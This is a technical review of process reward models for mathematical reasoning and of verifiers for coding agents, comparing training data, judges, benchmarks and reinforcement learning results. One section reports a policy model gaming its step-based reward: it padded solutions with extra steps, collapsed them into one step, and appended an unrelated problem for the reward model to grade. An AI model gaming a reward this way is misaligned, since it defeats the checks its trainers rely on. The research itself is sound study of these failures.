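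PRMs still need good labels, even with cheaper substitutes for step annotation. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on the filtered data, had the best overall result.

### Voting without a reference answer

AURORA needs questions with known answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested whether more judging could replace those answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B judged them. In the best version, the judge assessed each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided each step's label. The team then trained PRMs that write their verdicts as text, either directly or after an explanation.

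| How the judge produced the labels | F1 on ProcessBench, direct verdicts | F1 on ProcessBench, explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| One assessment | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One assessment, then a critique and revision | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Reference answer shown | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 assessments, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 assessments, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step did slightly better than showing the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where a judge that knows the answer approves flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when it is wrong. If they are right, anchoring could also affect AURORA's labels. But showing the reference answer still raised F1 by 2.5 to 3.4 points over a single assessment without it, so it helped overall despite any anchoring. The table also has no results for voting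 combined with reference answers, which is the method AURORA uses, so it gives no reason to withhold an available answer.

Voting can also make up for a smaller judge. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, step-level voting raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1, compared with 63.9 for a single assessment by the 32B judge.

Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the synthetic labels. A single assessment by the judge matched the hand labels on 76% of the steps, and the majority vote of 16 assessments matched on 89%. If the assessments had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 99% of the time. The gap suggests that the judge repeats many of its mistakes in every assessment, so adding assessments can't remove them. The same limit applies to AURORA's ensemble, which varies the prompt but always uses the same judge.

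#### Using the labels as a reward

The PRM that explains its verdicts was a better reward for reinforcement learning than the PRM that gives direct verdicts, although it had a lower F1 on ProcessBench. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each reward and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 47.4% with the PRM that explains its verdicts, 44.1% with the one that gives direct verdicts, and 43.9% with a reward that only checked the final answer against the known one. In the PRM runs, the reward was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, so the step verdicts contributed only indirectly.

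Using the step verdicts directly gave the policy new ways to exploit the reward. When part of the reward was the share of steps marked correct, the policy began dividing simple calculations into many small steps. A problem it had solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39. When another rule divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. Without strict format rules, it also learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM graded that one instead. These failures come from how the training converts the verdicts into a reward, so accurate labels do not prevent them.

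### Solutions that correct themselves

Tan and colleagues instruct the judge to mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error. This works for Ana's original solution, where step 4 subtracts correctly from the wrong total and is therefore labelled 0. It is less clear what the judge should do when a later step repairs the error, as often happens in the long chains of thought in AURORA's pool.

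Suppose that step 3 gives a total of 52, step 4 rechecks the sum and changes it to 42, and step 5 gives the right change, 58. Labelling rules treat this solution very differently:

| Rule | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 0 | No label | No label |
| Every step after an error is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A step that repairs an error is correct | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard Monte Carlo label, with a completion policy that rechecks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

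Zhang and colleagues' judge follows the first rule, so their PRM gets no training on corrections. A judge could apply AURORA's instruction as either the second or the third rule, because step 4 responds to the error without relying on it. If the judge labels step 4 as 0, the solution gets the same labels as one that never notices the mistake. A policy trained on these scores would gain no reward by correcting itself.

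*Beyond the First Error* (2025) resolves the ambiguity with two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without fixing it or trying something new. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. These rules produce the third row of the table.

The fourth row has the opposite fault because the wrong sum in step 3 gets a 1. Xie and colleagues correct such labels with a judge that also reads the completion. If the completion had to fix a flaw in the step, the judge marks the step as incorrect, even though the final answer is right. Corrections of other mistakes do not count against the step.

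### One model family in four roles

In AURORA, one of the source policies, the model that splits the solutions, the judge and the model from which the PRM starts are all from the Qwen family. If Qwen models share a misconception, the source policy can write it into a solution, the judge can mark that step as correct, and the PRM may already have the misconception before training. Averaging over prompts does not expose the error if the judge marks the step as correct under every prompt, because the label is then 1, the same as for a step that is clearly correct.

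*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of bias across 37 models and nine sets of tasks. Models judged whole solutions written by themselves, by other models in the same family and by models from other families. The paper measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right.

Suppose a model solves half of its problems, and a judge accepts 90% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75% are right, a gain of 25 percentage points over the model's original 50%. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 10 points.

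Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the judge came from a different family and the smallest when a model judged itself. The gain also fell as the judge's own solutions became more similar to those it was judging. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. A stronger Qwen judge would therefore not necessarily fix the problem for Qwen solutions.

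Familiar style may not be the only cause. The newer reasoning models gained least from judging themselves, and they often recheck their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1 to 2% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The errors that remain after a model checks its own work may be ones it cannot detect. Older models, including Qwen2.5, gained more from self-judging, so the bias may be milder for AURORA's judge. The study also tested judges that graded whole solutions without a reference answer, while AURORA's judge has the answer and grades single steps.

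In a mixed pool, even a mild bias in the judge can lead the PRM to reward a policy's style. If the judge misses more errors in Qwen solutions than in Llama solutions, the PRM can lower its loss by scoring Qwen's style higher. It would then overrate any new policy that writes like Qwen. ScalePRM provides no evidence about the size of this effect, because one Qwen model generated its solutions and another judged them.

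A developer could replace one of the prompts with a judge from another model family, so that the average reflects disagreement between models. The developer could also measure the bias directly by having people label some steps from each source policy and comparing how often the judge misses an error. If the judge misses 10% of one policy's errors and 20% of another's, about 200 faulty steps from each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

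## Does the resulting model judge varied policies better?

Tan and colleagues tested Universal-PRM-7B, the PRM they trained with AURORA, on solutions by several policies. It scored slightly higher than the previous best PRM of its size on ProcessBench and much higher on UniversalBench, their own benchmark. Neither result shows how well it judges solutions from a policy it never trained on, or how much the variety of training solutions helped.

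### Two benchmarks with human labels

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A PRM's answer for where a solution goes wrong is the first step it scores below a cutoff. For Ana's solution, the only correct answer is step 3, so a PRM that approves step 3 and rejects step 4 gets no credit.

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to at least three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. They kept a solution only if three of up to five experts agreed on the first error, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%. The benchmark therefore over-represents errors that experts can agree on, and a PRM will probably encounter less clear-cut errors in use.

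As a harmonic mean, the F1 score is low if a PRM does badly on either the faulty or the correct solutions. On GSM8K, *FreePRM* (2025) gives the Math-Shepherd PRM 32.4% on faulty solutions and 91.7% on correct ones, so its F1 is:

2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9

The ordinary average would be 62.1. A PRM that accepts every solution would have an average of 50 but an F1 of 0.

Three of the twelve models that wrote the solutions are also on the list of policies in AURORA's appendix:

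| Models that wrote the solutions | Cases in ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B (on AURORA's list) | 1,054 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 72B | 768 |
| Five other Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models | 1,312 |
| Llama-3-8B and 70B | 266 |

More than two thirds of the cases come from models that are not on the list, but these models all belong to the Llama and Qwen families, which are represented on it. The sampling settings are also close to AURORA's, with the same temperature and a top-p of 0.9. ProcessBench can therefore test whether a PRM works for models related to its source policies, but it has no solutions from an unfamiliar family.

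UniversalBench has 662 problems and 1,849 solutions by seven models, including long chains of thought. People labelled every step, and the F1 score depends on the PRM's verdicts on all steps, including those after the first error. On Ana's solution, a PRM that approves step 3 and rejects step 4 would now get one of those two steps right.

Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable, even though both are called F1. The usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one verdict, and it can be high even for a PRM that always gives the same verdict. If 43% of the steps are correct, a PRM that approves every step has a precision of 0.43, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.60 for correct steps, but it would score 0 under the ProcessBench formula.

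### A small lead on ProcessBench

Three of the PRMs that Tan and colleagues compared started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which removes one of the rival explanations for a difference between them. infly's model card gives these F1 scores:

| Part of ProcessBench | PRM800K model | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Universal-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.2 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
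| OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 44.3 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Average | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.3 |

Nearly all of the lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B comes from the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where the two PRMs differ by 3.4 points. On the other three parts, they differ by 0.1 points. The GSM8K part has only 400 solutions, so chance alone moves a score by about 2 points in either direction, and the 3.4-point difference is weak evidence that one PRM is better.

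Universal-PRM-7B was also given the reference answers for its headline score on ProcessBench, while the Qwen PRM was not. Without them, Universal-PRM-7B's lead shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2, so the two PRMs are practically equal on this benchmark.

### A larger lead on UniversalBench

| Part of UniversalBench | Math-Shepherd PRM | PRM800K model | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Universal-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
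| AIME, long | **60.0** | 57.1 | 49.0 | 59.5 |
| AMC, long | 14.1 | 56.8 | 61.6 | **76.2** |
| IMO, long | 57.6 | **65.4** | 45.3 | 62.8 |
| Olympiads, long | 49.3 | 54.9 | 60.2 | **65.5** |
| GSM8K, short | 40.8 | 89.6 | 88.8 | **91.9** |
| Olympiads, short | 24.3 | 74.0 | 73.7 | **80.2** |
| MATH, short | 43.9 | 81.9 | 80.7 | **85.8** |
| Average | 41.4 | 68.5 | 65.6 | **74.5** |

Universal-PRM-7B's scores here seem to rely on reference answers too, since their average matches the one Tan and colleagues report with references. Without reference answers, it still scores more than 8 points higher than the Qwen PRM.

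Universal-PRM-7B leads the Qwen PRM by 12 points on the long solutions and by 5 on the short ones. One would expect a larger lead on long solutions if long chains of thought in the training pool had supplied prefixes that the Qwen PRM never saw. But the Math-Shepherd PRM scored half a point higher than Universal-PRM-7B on long AIME solutions, and the PRM800K model scored 2.6 points higher on long solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

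The Math-Shepherd result is probably weak evidence of how well that PRM judges steps. The PRM scored 60.0 on AIME but only 14.1 on AMC, an easier competition. The gap could arise if it labels most steps the same way and that label happens to score better on AIME than on AMC.

#### Why a PRM with one source policy did so well

The PRM800K model is more of a challenge to the idea that variety is what counts. It was trained on data from a single source policy, yet it averaged 68.5, while the Qwen PRM, trained on data from several, averaged 65.6. The whole lead comes from long IMO solutions, where the PRM800K model scored 20 points higher. Without them, the two PRMs would tie at 69.0. Even a tie is surprising, because the Qwen PRM scored 17 points higher on ProcessBench.

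The reversal may be partly due to which models wrote the test solutions. The Qwen PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models, and models of that family wrote 69% of the solutions in ProcessBench. UniversalBench includes more text unfamiliar to the Qwen PRM, such as long chains of thought, which would reduce its advantage. The PRM800K model would not have this advantage on either benchmark, because both consist of other models' solutions.

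Human labels may help the PRM800K model judge solutions from other models. Zheng and colleagues suspected that Monte Carlo labels transfer badly to other models' steps, and a comparison in *FreePRM* is consistent with this. A Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd, which has Monte Carlo labels, averaged 28.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM800K model. On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd model accepted 95% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4% of the faulty ones. Each dataset has a single source policy, so variety cannot explain the gap. The GPT-4 model that generated PRM800K's solutions was also much stronger than the Mistral model behind Math-Shepherd, and its mistakes were probably more like those of the models in the benchmark.

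PRM800K also contains many wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. A PRM trained on carefully labeled solutions from one well-chosen policy can apparently judge other policies' solutions better than a PRM trained on several related policies, at least on some kinds of problem.

### What else differed between the PRMs

The three PRMs with the same starting model differ in almost everything else:

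| | PRM800K model | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Universal-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source policies | One, built on GPT-4 | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | Five or seven, including Llama and Qwen models |
| Labels | Human | Judge and completions that agree | Judge's verdicts, averaged over prompts |
| Steps after the first error | Usually no label | No label | Labelled |
| Training samples | 264,000 | About 1.5 million | 690,000 |
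| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Reference answers in training | No | No | For half of the samples |

Any of these rows could contribute to the result, especially the labels after the first error. UniversalBench scores every step, including those after the first error, which Universal-PRM-7B was trained to judge and the other two mostly were not. If Ana's solution continued for ten more steps after the wrong sum, Universal-PRM-7B would have been trained to reject every step that relies on that sum, while the other two would have to generalise from steps up to the first error. ProcessBench ignores these later steps, and Universal-PRM-7B's lead over the Qwen PRM almost disappears there.

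Longer solutions can have more steps after an error, so this explanation also predicts a larger lead on them. The scores on long chains of thought are therefore not enough to separate this explanation from the benefit of including long solutions in the training pool.

UniversalBench also cannot serve as a test on new policies, because some or all of its solutions may come from models that also wrote training solutions. Tan and colleagues do not name the training policies in the main text, and the generators they list in the appendix are the same seven models that wrote the benchmark's solutions. They describe no test with a policy deliberately kept out of training.

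Tan and colleagues also did not vary the number of policies or prompts. A natural comparison would have been a PRM trained on one policy's solutions with the same judge, loss and sample size. They did not train a policy with the PRM's scores either, so we don't know how well the PRM resists exploitation during reinforcement learning.

### Independent tests

The best independent evidence comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce AI Research. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof. All three models came out after AURORA, so none can have been one of its source policies. Mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, the same rule that AURORA's judge followed.

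Pandit and colleagues scored the models on judging each step, judging whether the whole solution was free of errors, and finding the first error. Each score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on faulty items, as on ProcessBench.

| Model | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
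| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 22.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |

Universal-PRM-7B was the best PRM at judging single steps. It rejected 48% of the faulty steps, while the two Qwen PRMs rejected 28% and 22%. But it was no better at finding the first error in a solution, so the extra faulty steps it caught were largely ones after the first error. This fits the explanation that it benefited from labels on such steps.

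Universal-PRM-7B also wrongly flagged an error in 13 of 18 fully correct solutions, compared with 10 for the smaller Qwen PRM and 8 for the larger one. These counts are inferred from the published percentages, which for these PRMs are consistent with 18 correct and 82 faulty solutions, only half of the benchmark. With so few correct solutions, the differences in the last two columns are uncertain. Universal-PRM-7B found the first error in 20 of the 82 faulty solutions, and the Qwen PRMs found it in 21 and 23.

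One comparison in the table is encouraging. AURORA's PRM rejected three times as many faulty steps as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the much larger model that supplied its training labels. Qwen rejected only 15% of them when Pandit and colleagues prompted it to check solutions. It had reference answers and several prompts when it labelled AURORA's training data, so those labels were probably better than its verdicts in this test. The PRM seems to have kept some of that benefit on proofs by unfamiliar policies.

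The test changes both the policy and the kind of problem, so it cannot show how much each one lowers the scores. All the PRMs scored far below GPT-5. Even gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, scored 70.9 on single steps.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved further from mathematics with *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of 3,595 solutions by 15 models to problems in science and logic. They tested 13 PRMs, including Universal-PRM-7B. For PRMs with numerical scores, they chose a separate cutoff in each of nine subjects, using 40 labelled examples. The PRMs were still much worse at detecting errors than in mathematics. They tended to overlook errors, while general language models tended to report too many. Most of these PRMs had been trained only on mathematics, and training on varied policies does not make up for a lack of varied subjects.

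### Later ProcessBench scores

Universal-PRM-7B soon lost its lead on ProcessBench. In April 2025, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) introduced two PRMs of the same size that scored 75.0 and 76.0. Their labels came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that beat every PRM in the comparison. In *GenPRM*, published the same month, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs that write out an analysis of each step and run code to check it before judging it. These PRMs can also judge a step several times and average the results.

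| Model | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight judgements | 82.6 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight judgements | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| ActPRM-X (7B), from the active-learning study | 76.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one judgement | 75.2 |
| Universal-PRM-7B, with reference answers | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |

Tables from 2026 are still similar. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B first among PRMs trained on step labels, with the same score of 78.3, though it leaves out GenPRM. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) gives Universal-PRM-7B exactly the scores that infly published, as do Zhao and colleagues. These entries appear to be copied, so they do not confirm the original result. o1-mini's score from 2024 shows that general reasoning models had also overtaken PRMs on this benchmark before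 AURORA appeared.

Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM on data with little variety. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all the solutions, and they needed only 23,000 examples, all on problems from MATH. A PRM they trained on the same data to give verdicts without an analysis scored 60.0, about 15 points less than GenPRM-7B with one judgement. The way a PRM reaches its verdict can thus change its score by far more than the small differences between the other 7B models in the table.

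GenPRM also worked with a policy from another family. Zhao and colleagues had Gemma-3-12b-it revise its solutions using criticism from GenPRM-7B. Over three rounds, Gemma's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 55.4%. When Gemma criticised its own solutions instead, it reached only 50.8%. A PRM evidently doesn't need to be trained on many policies to help an unfamiliar one, though GenPRM might have benefited from such training.

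A higher ProcessBench score also does not guarantee better search. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) used six PRMs to guide a Mistral and a Qwen policy, each in three settings. Three of the PRMs show the pattern:

| PRM | F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench | Accuracy with the Mistral policy | Accuracy with the Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.2 | 49.6 to 54.2 | 80.0 to 82.2 |
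| PRM800K model | 66.5 | 44.2 to 49.6 | 81.0 to 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.1 | 48.0 to 51.2 | 81.2 to 82.8 |

For the Mistral policy, the PRM with the lowest F1 gave the best results. Finding the first error in a fixed set of solutions is a different task from choosing among a policy's own candidates, and a PRM can be better at one than at the other.

### Testing each policy as a newcomer

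To test whether variety helps with new policies, a developer could train PRMs on different sets of source policies, then score every policy's solutions with every PRM. With seven policies, this would take 15 PRMs: one trained on all seven, seven that each leave out a different policy, and seven trained on a single policy each.

Everything else has to stay fixed, including the starting model, the judge, the loss, the questions and the number of solutions per question. The full mixture could use one solution per question from each of the seven policies, while a single-policy PRM uses seven from its one policy. When one policy is left out, the other six can take turns supplying the missing solution. None of the PRMs should receive reference answers. The test problems must not appear in training, a precaution Zheng and colleagues took when they trained their PRM800K model.

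Write F_all(j) for the F1 of the full-mixture PRM on policy j's solutions, F_−j(j) for the PRM that left out policy j, and F_i(j) for the PRM trained only on policy i. Two differences then answer separate questions:

- Cost of being new: F_all(j) − F_−j(j)
- Benefit of mixing for a new policy: F_−j(j) − the average of F_i(j) over all i other than j

If the three scores are 72, 70 and 61, leaving policy j out of training lowers the score by only 2 points, and training on the mix of other policies adds 9. If they are 72, 62 and 61, the mix adds only 1 point for an unseen policy, and the full PRM's high score comes from having trained on policy j. AURORA's published scores are compatible with either case.

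The comparison must use solutions from the same policy because some policies make errors that are easier to catch. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both detected errors by Claude Sonnet 4 most easily and errors by Gemini least easily. A low score on a policy left out of training could therefore result from subtle mistakes rather than unfamiliar ones.

Leaving out one Qwen model while other Qwen models remain would be an easy test, so the developer should also leave out whole families. The developer can test prompts the same way, leaving out each one in turn. People would need to label every step in the test set so that the developer can compute both kinds of F1 and check whether an advantage comes only from steps after the first error. UniversalBench has about 264 solutions per policy. If half of these were faulty, a ProcessBench-style F1 for one policy would vary by about 3 points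 by chance, so small effects would show only in the average over policies.

A developer could run a check on existing data without new training runs, because ProcessBench records which model wrote each case. They could compare Universal-PRM-7B with the Qwen PRM on the 1,054 cases written by models on AURORA's list, and again on the other 2,346. If Universal-PRM-7B did better only on the first group, its advantage would probably depend on having seen those policies. The two PRMs would still differ in labels, data and loss, and only new training runs can remove those differences.

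## How much does mixing policies help when other factors are held fixed?

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025), a software engineering study, comes closest to a controlled test. It trained reward models on one policy's attempts, on another's, or on both. The reward model trained on both was slightly better at scoring good attempts above bad ones, but it did not clearly pick a working attempt more often. These reward models score whole attempts, so the result applies to PRMs only by analogy. The few comparisons that use PRMs change other factors as well as the policy.

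### One policy's attempts, another's, or both

The agents in this study receive a report of a problem in a real codebase. They read files, run commands and edit code for up to 100 turns, then submit a patch. A *trajectory* is the record of one such attempt. The reward model, which Shum and colleagues call a verifier, takes the trajectory and the patch as input and predicts whether the agent solved the problem, YES or NO. If it gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

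The training labels come from tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. These labels don't depend on a completion policy, so any difference between the training sets comes from the trajectories.

The target policies were Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The on-policy training set held the target's own trajectories, the off-policy set held trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4, and the mixed set held both kinds. Shum and colleagues then scored 32 trajectories for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and computed three measures:

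- AUC is the chance that a random successful trajectory scores higher than a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the observed success rates. If half the trajectories score 0.9 but succeed 70% of the time, and the rest score 0.2 but succeed 30% of the time, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Lower is better.
- The resolve rate is the share of tasks solved by the highest-scoring of the 32 trajectories.

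| Target policy | Training data | AUC | ECE | Resolve rate, best-of-32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | On-policy | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Off-policy | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Mixed | **0.804** | **0.033** | **59.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | On-policy | 0.727 | **0.067** | **71.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Off-policy | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Mixed | **0.751** | 0.082 | 70.2 |

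Mixing raised the AUC by about 0.02 for both targets. It greatly improved calibration for Flash, but for Max the on-policy verifier was slightly better calibrated. The mixed verifier had the highest resolve rate for Flash and the lowest for Max.

The differences in resolve rate are too small to interpret. With 500 tasks, one percentage point is five tasks, and the mixed verifier solved five more tasks than the on-policy one for Flash and four fewer for Max. If two equally good verifiers got different outcomes on 50 of the 500 tasks, chance alone would typically separate their totals by about seven tasks.

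Training only on Claude's trajectories also reduced performance very little. The off-policy verifiers were within 0.01 of the on-policy ones in AUC and within half a point in resolve rate. Mixing is supposed to reduce the loss from training on another policy's trajectories, so it had little room to help here.

### Better ordering without better selection

A verifier can have a higher AUC than another and still do worse at best-of-32 selection, because AUC counts every pair of a successful and a failed trajectory, while best-of-32 selects only the top-scored trajectory for each task. Suppose 16 of the 32 trajectories for a task are successful. One verifier ranks a single failure first, then all the successes, then the other failures. It orders 240 of the 256 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.94, but selects a failure. Another ranks one success first, then all the failures, then the other successes,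 so it selects a success despite an AUC of only 0.06.

Shum and colleagues also compute AUC over all 16,000 trajectories together, so most of the pairs compared come from different tasks. A verifier can therefore score well by recognising easy tasks. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the others. A verifier that gives every trajectory 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.1 on the hard ones is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90, higher than any in the table. But it gives all attempts at the same task the same score, so its best-of-32 choice is no better than a random one. Part of the gain from mixing could therefore come from better estimates of task difficulty. Computing AUC separately for each task and averaging the results would show how much.

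### Was the amount of data equal?

Shum and colleagues do not report how many examples each of the three training sets contains. They kept the total fixed when they varied the ratio of successes to failures, but they don't mention doing so when they varied the policies. If the mixed set combined the other two, it was about twice as large, and the extra data could explain its higher AUC.

More data improved their verifiers. The ECE was 0.481 with 500 training examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Best-of-N selection improved little beyond about 25,000 examples, but the scores of successful and failed trajectories kept moving further apart. A larger mixed set should therefore improve AUC and calibration more than selection, which is roughly what the table shows.

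Another of their comparisons suggests how much such details matter. They trained verifiers on different collections of tasks, including one verifier trained only on SWE-rebench, the collection used in the policy comparison. On Max's trajectories, this verifier had an AUC of 0.774 and a resolve rate of 71.8%, compared with 0.751 and 70.2% for the mixed-policy verifier. The reason for this gap is unclear, but the difference in AUC is as large as the gain from mixing policies.

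The ratio of successes to failures in the training data affected calibration much more than mixing did. With one success for every eight failures, only 11% of the training examples were successes, while Flash succeeds in 52% of its attempts and Max in 67%. The verifier's scores were far too low, with an ECE of 0.349 for Flash and 0.541 for Max. With two successes for every failure, the ECE fell to 0.080 for Flash and 0.121 for Max. Adding a weak source policy without rebalancing the data could therefore make calibration worse, even if the new trajectories are useful.

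### A policy outside the training pool

The final SWE-RM verifier learned from about 100,000 trajectories by Flash, Max and Claude Sonnet 4. Shum and colleagues also tested it on OpenHands-LM-32B, which is not among the listed source policies:

| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 41.6 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE, without running tests | 44.6 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
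| DeepSWE, running tests | 44.2 | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-RM | **48.8** | **62.0** | **74.6** |

These are best-of-32 resolve rates. SWE-RM also had the best AUC (0.748) and ECE (0.080) for OpenHands-LM-32B, so the verifier remained useful for a new policy. Its lead over the best older verifier was 4 points for this policy, compared with 7 for each of the Qwen policies. The lead could be smaller because the policy was unfamiliar to the verifier, but the policies also differ in strength and in how often they produce a right answer.

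The comparison with older verifiers gives little evidence about the effect of mixing. The SWE-Gym verifier was also trained on mixed data, but it had only 2,636 examples from 11 code repositories and a context window of 32,000 tokens. SWE-RM had examples from about 170 repositories and a window of 256,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited SWE-RM to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of Max's trajectories, and the resolve rate fell from 74.4% to 67.4%. The longer window alone added 7 points, as much as SWE-RM's lead over the best older verifier.

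All the policies also worked through similar software, so even a new policy's trajectories have familiar commands and layout. This may also be why the agent reward model by Xia and colleagues transferred well.

### Equal selection, different results in reinforcement learning

Shum and colleagues began their study with two early verifiers that were almost equally good at selection, with A improving the resolve rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. When they used the verifiers' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, training with A improved the policy steadily, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

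The resolve rate did not reflect how much the verifiers' scores differed in quality. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. B often gave successful trajectories low scores and failed ones high scores. Many such errors need not affect best-of-N if the highest-scoring trajectory is successful, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

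It would be tempting to credit A's mixed training data, but A and B differed in more than policies:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Policies | On-policy and off-policy | Off-policy only |
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Task collections | Several | SWE-rebench only |

The separate comparisons suggest that policies explain only part of the 0.095 gap in AUC. Moving from off-policy to mixed data raised the AUC by about 0.025, and moving from a 1:4 to a 2:1 ratio raised it by about 0.015. Together, these gains make up less than half of the gap.

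#### What the reward has to get right

Calibration does not guarantee that the average training update is unbiased, contrary to what Shum and colleagues argue. For example, if a policy succeeds on half of its attempts and a verifier scores every attempt 0.5, the verifier is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from.

The training algorithm, GSPO, also removes some calibration errors. It samples 16 attempts at each task, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a verifier overrates all 16 attempts by 0.2, the subtraction cancels the error. The order and spacing of the scores within a task matter most, and neither the pooled AUC nor the ECE measures them directly. So poor calibration may have been partly a symptom of B's problems, because a verifier that confuses success and failure will usually give inaccurate probabilities too.

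In the main training runs, the policy was a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B model, which was not one of SWE-RM's source policies. The best reward was a hybrid that combined the verifier's score with the test results:

- If the patch passed the tests, the reward was 1 plus the score.
- If the agent submitted a patch that failed, the reward was the score alone.
- If the agent did not finish, the reward was the score minus 0.5.

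Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt could never earn more than a successful one. The verifier only separated attempts with the same test result. The hybrid raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified to 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the tests alone. The pattern was similar on other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
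|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | **22.4** | **35.7** | **20.0** | **32.5** |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

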